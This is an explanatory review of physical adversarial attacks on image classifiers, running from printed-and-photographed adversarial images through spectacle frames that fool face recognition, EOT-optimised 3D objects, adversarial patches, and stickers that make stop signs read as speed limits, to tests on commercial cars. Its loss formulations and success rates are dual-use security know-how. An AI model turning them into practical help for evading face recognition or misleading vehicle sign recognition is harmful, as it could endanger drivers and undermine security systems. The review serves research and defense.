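In all the attacks on image classifiers described so far, the attacker gives the network exact pixel values. Many real systems get their pictures from a camera instead, and the ink, lighting or lens might erase a perturbation of a few grey levels. In July 2016, in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing adversarial images and photographing them with a phone. The classifier still got many of them wrong. Of the three attacks they tried, FGSM was the least effective on image files but the most effective on photographed prints.

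### From file to paper and back

They attacked Inception v3 with FGSM, BIM and the iterative least-likely method, each with ε at 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. The pictures then went through five steps:

1. Arrange clean and attacked versions of several images on a page, with a QR code in each corner.
2. Print the page on an office printer at 600 dots per inch.
3. Photograph it with a Nexus 5x phone.
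4. Find the four QR codes by software, correct the perspective, and crop out each picture at its original size.
5. Classify the cropped pictures.

The photographer held the phone by hand and pointed it roughly straight at the page in ordinary indoor light. Distance, angle and lighting varied slightly between photos, but nobody deliberately made the conditions difficult. The attack algorithms did not account for changes introduced by the printer or camera.

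The researchers tested each combination of attack and ε on two sets of 102 images. One set was chosen at random. The other contained only images for which the attack had already worked digitally, meaning that the network classified the clean file correctly, left the correct class out of its top five for the attacked file, and gave its first choice a probability of at least 0.8. An attacker with the network's weights can select images this way before printing anything. The researchers discarded any photo in which the software could not find all four QR codes, so many of the results come from slightly fewer than 102 images.

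### Counting the attacks that fail on paper

Accuracy on the photographs mixes errors caused by the attack with errors caused by the camera. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after a transformation T:

d = Σₖ C(Xₖ)(1 − C(X′ₖ))C(T(X′ₖ)) / Σₖ C(Xₖ)(1 − C(X′ₖ))

Here Xₖ is a clean image, X′ₖ is its attacked version, and C is 1 if the network gives the correct label and 0 if it doesn't.

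Suppose the network classifies eight of ten clean images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify five of those eight. If the network classifies two of those five correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 2/5, or 40%. The other five images don't count, because the network misclassified two of them before the attack and still classified three correctly after it.

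A low destruction rate doesn't prove that the perturbation survived, because an attack also counts as surviving when the photograph is so poor that the network would have misclassified even the clean picture.

### Random images

These are the top-1 results for random images at ε = 16:

| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on attacked photos | Accuracy on clean photos | Destruction rate |
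|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative least-likely | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing FGSM images barely changed the network's accuracy on them. The iterative least-likely method had fooled the network on nearly every digital file, but accuracy on photos of its printed images was only 11 percentage points lower than on photos of clean images. Clean accuracy differs between the rows partly because each condition used different images.

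The often quoted figure that 87% of adversarial images survive being photographed comes from FGSM's destruction rate of 12.5%, and it applies only to images that had already fooled the network as digital files. The network misclassified 63.6% of all photographs of adversarial images in that condition, but it also misclassified 20.2% of the photographs of clean images. For about a third of the adversarial photographs, the correct class was not among the network's top five predictions.

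The 87% also comes from very few images. FGSM had fooled the network on about 50 of the 102 files, so a rate of 12.5% almost certainly means 6 out of 48. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 6% to 25%.

Popular Science's *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things* gave a higher figure, reporting that the algorithm failed to put the correct answer among its top five guesses 97% of the time. The paper's final version contains no success rate that high, but it gives 97.0% and 97.9% as top-5 destruction rates for the iterative least-likely method, so the article may have reported the attack's failures as successes.

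### Images chosen in advance

When the experiment used only images on which an attack had already fooled the classifier with high confidence, FGSM's adversarial examples were more likely to survive being printed and photographed, but those from the iterative attacks were less likely to survive. The iterative result is unexpected, because this selection should favor the attacker. The table gives top-1 destruction rates.

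| ε (0–255 scale) | FGSM, random | FGSM, chosen | BIM, random | BIM, chosen | Least-likely, random | Least-likely, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The network had misclassified the digital file of every chosen image, so the destruction rate for these images equals the network's accuracy on their photographs. At ε = 16, the network classified 5.1% of the FGSM photographs correctly. It also misclassified 18.2% of the clean photographs in that condition, so the attack didn't cause every error.

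With a larger perturbation, FGSM images were much more likely to still fool the classifier after being printed and photographed, although the size hardly affects how often they fool it as digital files. Larger perturbations similarly help FGSM images transfer to other networks.

### Why the weakest attack survived best

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that printing and photographing are more likely to destroy the perturbations made by iterative attacks because they are subtler. If so, the high confidence an iterative attack achieves on an image file depends on a precise combination of pixel values, and choosing images by confidence selects fragile perturbations. This resembles the overfitting explanation for why iterative examples transfer less well to other networks.

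Their figures also allow two other explanations. The first is that the attacks were tested on different kinds of image. The iterative least-likely method fooled the network on nearly every image it had classified correctly, including those it recognised most securely, while FGSM fooled it on little more than half, presumably the easier ones. The images chosen at ε = 16 fit this pattern. The network correctly classified 81.8% of the clean photographs for the FGSM set, 93.3% for BIM and 95.8% for least-likely, so the images in the FGSM set were easier to misclassify even without an attack.

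This can't explain the whole difference, because the methods rank in the same order on random images when all photographs are included. The network correctly classified 36.4% of the attacked photographs for FGSM, 49.0% for BIM and 60.0% for the iterative least-likely method. The gap between FGSM and the iterative least-likely method is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between FGSM and BIM is less certain with about 100 photographs for each method.

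The second explanation, that FGSM usually makes a larger total change than an iterative attack at the same ε, doesn't fit the results well on its own. At ε = 16 the iterative least-likely method takes 20 steps of one grey level, so the root-mean-square change would be about 4.5 levels even if the direction of each step were random. FGSM at ε = 2 changes each value by only 2 levels, yet photographing destroyed 49.5% of the chosen FGSM images, compared with 87.5% of the iterative ones, whose perturbations were larger. The two sets contained different images, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the iterative perturbations were more delicate and not just smaller.

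FGSM's changes to an image are durable but also the most visible, as the blog post *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* notes. Even so, a bird altered by FGSM still looks like a somewhat noisy picture of a bird. The post also points out that the paper doesn't report whether a photographed image keeps the wrong label it had as a file, which an attacker who wants one particular label would need to know.

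Printing also changed the ranking of attacks in a much larger experiment. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 attacked images of the bubbles that voters fill in on ballots. Attacks limited by the L2 and L∞ norms were the most effective on the digital images, but attacks limited by the L1 or L2 norm, depending on the model, were the most effective after printing.

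### Brightness, blur and compression

Photographing an image changes it in many ways at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also tested simpler transformations by computer. They used the same 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet images for every test and reported detailed results for ε = 16.

Changing the brightness or contrast had little effect on any of the attacks, with destruction rates below 5% for FGSM and BIM and below 20% for the iterative least-likely method. Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression had higher destruction rates, up to 80–90% for the iterative attacks, but no transformation destroyed every adversarial example. FGSM was again the most robust attack and the iterative least-likely method the least.

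This pattern supports the explanation based on fine detail. A brightness change shifts neighbouring pixels together and keeps the differences between them, except where pixel values are clipped. Blur averages those differences away, noise disturbs them at random, and JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely than broad areas of colour. Because every test used the same 1,000 images and applied each transformation identically, chance variation between photographs can't explain the results. But the destruction rate covers only the images that each attack fooled, and these sets of images still differ in how secure they were.

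Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) studied JPEG compression separately in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, varying the size of the FGSM perturbation. They attacked OverFeat, an older ImageNet network with 58% accuracy on clean images, and compressed the attacked images at quality level 75.

| ε (0–255 scale) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|
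| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression undid much of the damage at ε = 1 but little at ε = 10. This is consistent with the photograph results, where large FGSM perturbations also survived better.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well as compression. They randomly shuffled among the pixels the changes that compression had made to each attacked image, then added the shuffled changes to that image. At ε = 1, this lowered accuracy to 7%, whereas compression raised it to 48%. The benefit therefore depends on where compression changes the image as well as how much. They had expected that compression might remove perturbations unlike anything in ordinary JPEG pictures, but concluded that they did not yet understand why it reverses small ones.

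### A phone app that the attacker had not seen

In the main experiment, the attacker had the weights of the network that classified the photographs. A later version of the paper added a demonstration without that access. Kurakin and colleagues used their own Inception network to attack images, printed the results, and pointed a phone at them. The phone ran TensorFlow's open-source camera demo, an app that classifies the camera's view with a different network. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine as a "washer" but misclassified the attacked versions. The team repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016, a computer-security event.

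They showed the app only a few images and didn't report a success rate. The demonstration shows that an adversarial image can survive both the camera and the change of network, but not how often this happens. Together, the two may lower the success rate more than either would alone, since an image has to withstand the camera and also fool a network it wasn't made for. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues tested attacks on ballot classifiers in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026). They found that the gap between results on digital files and on paper was even larger for attacks without access to the model than for attacks with it.

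### A lower bound, under easy conditions

Kurakin and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they computed the perturbations without accounting for the camera. An attacker who accounted for the printing and photographing should be able to succeed more often.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested this by repeating the experiment with a ResNet-50, a colour laser printer and an iPhone 13 Pro. At each step they printed the current image, photographed it, and computed the loss on the photograph. They could not differentiate through the printer and camera, so in the backward pass they treated both as leaving the image unchanged. Athalye and colleagues had broken thermometer encoding with a similar substitution. The substitution suits sign-based attacks particularly well, because these attacks need only the direction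 of the change, and making a pixel brighter in the file usually makes it brighter in the photograph.

The experiment used six images. The network classified five of the clean images correctly, both as files and on paper. The table gives the number classified correctly after printing and photographing.

| ε (0–255 scale) | FGSM | FGSM with printer and camera | PGD | PGD with printer and camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
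| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Including the printer and camera made the attack stronger in every case except FGSM at ε = 2. At ε = 4, a quarter of the largest budget in the 2016 experiment, PGD caused an error on every image. This supports the claim of a lower bound, but six images are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and the attacker has to print and photograph a new page for every step. The plain attacks also didn't reproduce the reversal found in 2016, since PGD did at least as well as FGSM on paper at every budget. This is too little data to refute the earlier result, but it is a reason not to assume that one-step attacks always survive printing better.

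The lower bound applies only to the conditions of the test. An attack that allows for the camera should succeed more often on a flat page photographed from the front, but a steeper angle or a greater distance could lower the success rate. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* states that the printed images seem to work only when the picture is directly in front of the camera and the light, distance and angle vary little. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), which also uses the destruction rate, reports that changing the distance between the camera and the object severely disrupts most attacks.

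## From printed photographs to glasses, signs and solid objects

The attacker in the 2016 experiment controlled the whole picture, and the camera photographed it from the front. Someone who wants to mislead a camera in a street or building usually controls only one object in view, and the camera may see that object from many positions. As in the gradient-sign attacks, most researchers who took up this problem calculated the gradient of a differentiable loss with respect to whatever the attacker could change, and distinguished between causing any error and causing a chosen one. They abandoned the single step and, in most cases, the tiny change to every pixel.

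### Glasses that fool face recognition

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned spectacle frames that made face-recognition networks misidentify the wearer. The wearer could try to be identified as anyone else (a dodging attack) or as one particular person (an impersonation attack). The same group explained in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018) that these are untargeted and targeted attacks, respectively. They use the same losses as other attacks of those types.

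Sharif and colleagues first let the attacker change any pixel of the face in a digital photograph. Both attacks succeeded every time, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel, apparently on the 0–255 scale. But when they printed a perturbation and scanned it, the average error was 22.9, more than 13 times as large. This doesn't prove that printing would erase so small a change. In 2016, many FGSM images with changes of 16 grey levels or fewer still worked after being photographed, and an error that shifts neighbouring pixels together leaves much of the pattern intact. Sharif and colleagues also noted that nobody can repaint a face that precisely, which is a stronger reason to think the attack impractical.

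They therefore confined the change to the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and allowed those pixels to take any colour. To make the pattern survive printing and small movements, they minimised

Σₓ J(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

Here r is the pattern, t is the target person, and the sum runs over a set of photographs of the wearer. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of two penalties. Total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

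TV(r) = Σ √((r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})²)

One penalty favours smooth patterns, because cameras record abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels poorly. A row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 adds 1.8 to the penalty through its horizontal differences, while 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 adds only 0.6. The non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together each pixel's distances from 30 printable colours, so it is zero for a pixel that matches any of them. The attack took up to 300 steps along the gradient itself, not its sign, and moved the glasses frames slightly at each step.

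Three of the researchers wore the printed frames to attack two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the target's probability exceeded a threshold.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
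| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked for everyone, but how well impersonation worked depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. A threshold stopped two of the six impersonations completely. Wearer C was the only person who wore glasses in the smaller network's training photographs, and the standard frames never helped him dodge that network. His results against it come from larger frames that covered 10% of the image. The conditions also favoured the attack, since the wearers stood indoors at a fixed distance and kept a neutral expression.

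### The dispute over viewpoint

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the attacks then known would fail on a stop sign seen from an approaching car, because the sign changes size and angle in the picture. They altered pictures of stop signs with FGSM at ε = 51 on the 0–255 scale, with a 20-step iterative attack and with L-BFGS. They then printed the signs on office paper, photographed them from two distances, and ran the photographs through YOLO, an object detector, which has to find the objects in a scene as well as name them. The table gives the share of printed signs that YOLO detected.

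| Printed signs | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
| Clean, second set | 67% | 30% |
| FGSM, computed on a sign classifier | 47% | 7% |

At 0.5 metres, the iterative attack more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, it made almost no difference, but this was a weak test because YOLO also missed most of the clean signs at that distance. In the last row, contrary to the general pattern, signs with FGSM perturbations computed on a separate classifier fooled the detector more often from further away, though the set had only 30 signs. The Illinois group attributed this to coarser perturbations, which a camera can still resolve at a distance.

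They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera running. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one a sports ball, but in only two frames. They concluded that a car could protect itself by taking a majority vote over successive frames. They left open whether anyone could make a sign that misleads a network from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might prove to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

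Other researchers quickly disagreed. Goodfellow told Quartz that the altered signs clearly interfered with the detector, and Papernot said that a more sophisticated attacker would design a pattern for several angles. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, published within days, Athalye (2017) did this for a picture of a cat. The post also confirmed part of the Illinois argument. An ordinary adversarial image that Inception v3 labelled "desktop computer" went back to "tabby cat" when he enlarged it by a factor of 1.002, which adds about 0.6 of a pixel to the width of a 299-pixel image. When he instead optimised the image over many random rescalings, it kept the wrong label at every scale he targeted.

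### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed this into a general method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a range of conditions under which a camera might see the object, such as rotations, distances and lighting, and looks for the altered image x′ that does best on average:

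maximise E_τ[log p(t | τ(x′)) − λ · d(τ(x′), τ(x))]

Here τ is a transformation drawn at random from the chosen range, and E_τ is the average over these draws. The first term is the logarithm of the target's probability after the transformation. The second term penalises visible change, with weight λ. The distance d compares the transformed images because only these reach the camera. It uses a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people.

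For a solid object, x′ is the coloured pattern on its surface, and τ renders the object in a random pose. At each optimisation step, the attacker renders 40 pictures, at least eight of them new, and runs the classifier on each one. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel of every picture. For a fixed pose, each pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the surface plus a constant, so the attacker can also compute the gradient with respect to the surface pattern. The attacker then moves the pattern in the direction of the average gradient and clips it to valid colours.

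To see why averaging helps, suppose the gradients for one point on the surface are 5, −4 and −2 in three views, and those for another point are 1, 1 and 2. An attack on the first view alone would gain most from brightening the first point, but this would weaken the attack in the other two views. The average gradients are −0.33 and 1.33, so EOT relies mainly on the second point. Fine detail tends to behave like the first point, because a slight shift moves it to different pixels.

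Inception v3 gave the target label for an average of 96.4% of simulated views of 1,000 flat ImageNet pictures with random targets, and 83.4% of views of 200 simulated solid objects. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two of their designs and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it.

| Object | Target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
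| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network always recognised the unaltered prints. When it didn't call the altered turtle a rifle, it often chose a related label, such as "revolver" or "holster".

This result shows that a changing viewpoint is not enough to protect a classifier, but it doesn't fully answer the Illinois argument about cars. The simulated camera distance for the solid objects varied by only 20%, whereas the Illinois group tripled the distance and a driver passes through a much wider range. Athalye and colleagues also had the weights of the network they attacked, which was a classifier rather than a detector.

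Fooling a classifier from more viewpoints also requires a larger change. By Athalye and colleagues' measure, the average change per pixel was about a hundred times as large for the solid objects as for the flat pictures. Some of the patterns on the objects are plainly visible, although the turtle still looks like a turtle. They note that no method can succeed if the range of transformations is too wide for the permitted change.

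In December 2017, the Illinois researchers partly answered their own question. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) described a way to construct adversarial examples that fooled both YOLO and another standard detector and also worked on physical objects, though it needed large perturbations.

### Patches and stickers in plain view

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, stopped trying to hide the change. Their attack replaces part of the scene with a printed patch p, which it finds by solving

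maximise E_{x,l,τ}[log p(t | A(p, x, l, τ))]

where A pastes the patch into photograph x at location l after a random rotation and rescaling τ. This is EOT with an additional average over photographs, so the attacker doesn't need to know what else the camera will see. The basic version has no penalty for visibility.

In their demonstration, the network VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch was much more effective than a real picture of a toaster at the same size. Brown and colleagues suggest that the attack works because of how classifiers learn. Each training picture has only one label, even if it shows several objects, so the network learns to name the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any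 real object. If so, a detector that lists every object should report both a toaster and the banana.

"Adversarial Patch" dropped the requirement that the change be imperceptible, because an attacker may not need it. Many systems run without a person checking each picture, and someone who noticed the patch might mistake it for art. Justin Gilmer, a co-author, developed this objection into a broader critique of norm budgets the following year. The paper retains the L∞ limit only as an option for keeping the patch within ε of a harmless-looking design.

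For road signs, the camera itself limits how faint a change can be. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that a lens and sensor must be able to register the perturbation from a distance. An attacker also can't alter the background, which changes as the car moves. They therefore restricted the change to the sign with a mask M, which is 1 where the perturbation may go and 0 elsewhere, and minimised

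λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_i[J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t)]

The images xᵢ include both real photographs of the sign from different positions and synthetic variations, because simulation alone may miss physical effects. Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign in xᵢ. NPS is the printability penalty from the work on glasses.

Eykholt and colleagues tried to make two classifiers label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. One classifier was trained on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. For most of their tests, they shaped the mask so that the stickers resembled graffiti or abstract art, which people are used to ignoring.

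| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers, abstract art | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers, graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers, abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Each laboratory figure comes from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign, so 66.7% means 10 successes. All five failures of the graffiti stickers were at 10 feet or less. In the drive-by tests, a car approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles an hour, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame of the video. A majority vote over those frames would not have helped in any of these drives, because the classifier gave most of them the attacker's label.

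The subtle poster did best, but the attacker has to cover the whole sign with it. The stickers succeeded 100% of the time, though not always by a wide margin. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45°, the American classifier gave the speed limit sign a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

The researchers also cropped the sign out of every picture by hand, which made the classifier's job simpler than it would be in a car. When they cropped less precisely, the abstract stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on average for the American classifier and 60% for the German one. The classifiers gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The researchers had built both classifiers and knew the weights, and they left attacks without that access as an open question.

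### A sticker on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, left the objects alone and put a mostly transparent sticker over the camera lens. Small dots on the sticker appear in the picture as blurred, translucent patches, because they are far too close to the lens to be in focus. The optics therefore rule out the fine patterns of FGSM. Li and colleagues model each dot as

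new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · γ

where γ is the dot's colour and α is its opacity, which is highest at the centre and fades outwards. If α is 0.3, for instance, a dot with a red value of 1 raises the red value of a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, or about 76 grey levels. This is a far larger change than the usual L∞ budgets allow, but a faint blur still attracts little attention. The same dots appear in every picture, so one pattern has to work for every view of the chosen kind of object.

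This attack relies less on gradients. If a dot starts in the wrong place, the gradient may not indicate where to move it, and the printer could reproduce only certain colours reliably. Li and colleagues therefore tried each dot in many positions and colours, kept the best, and used gradient descent only to adjust the positions at the end.

Real stickers, tested on five pairs of original and target classes, lowered the network's accuracy to 27%. They produced the target label 52% of the time on average according to the paper's introduction, or 49.6% according to its abstract. In a simulation on ImageNet street signs, the dots lowered accuracy from 64% to 18% and produced the target label 33% of the time, averaged over 50 random targets.

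Some later attacks did not use gradients. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that casts a shadow on an object and chooses the shadow's shape by particle swarm optimisation, which compares many candidate solutions without using derivatives. The attack's designers chose this method because the gradients vanished or grew out of control.

### Tests on commercial systems

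In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the network's weights. Attacks on commercial products have succeeded less consistently. Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a third-party image-recognition app, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in a car under real driving conditions, and claims this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

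Attacks did much worse in a broader test. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. They concentrated on hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from detecting a real sign, and computed the stickers using publicly available models. The tests used stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour speed limit signs.

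The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, source model, sign and car, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. For one of the two successful combinations, however, the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%, so published rates could understate an attack's success on a car as well as overstate it.

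The attacks are unlikely to have failed because they were copied incorrectly. Before testing the cars, Wang and colleagues reproduced three attacks on the original researchers' models. The method of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with the published rate of 63.5%, and the other two matched or exceeded their published rates.

An attack can be expected to lose some effectiveness when the attacker has to work from a different model, as the transfer experiments on image files showed. Wang and colleagues identify another likely factor, which they call spatial memorisation. Once one of these commercial systems detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign.

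If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames and the system has 20 independent chances to detect it, the sign stays hidden throughout only 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, since an attack that works in one is likely to work in the next, so the true figure would usually be higher. Even so, when Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks to account for this memory, some fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even though the attackers had full access to the model.

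This partly supports the Illinois group's 2017 argument. They were right that a car doesn't have to rely on a single frame, though wrong to doubt that a pattern could work from many viewpoints. The memory protects a car against hidden signs better than the majority vote they proposed, under which an attack that works in 90% of frames would almost always succeed.

The same memory makes it easier to deceive a car with a fake sign, because one false detection is enough. If an attack works in 10% of frames and the frames are independent, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 frames. Wang and colleagues prove that, with this kind of memory, hiding a sign is at least as hard as making a false one appear. Their road tests covered only hiding attacks, so the 6.67% doesn't measure how well the same cars would resist fake signs.
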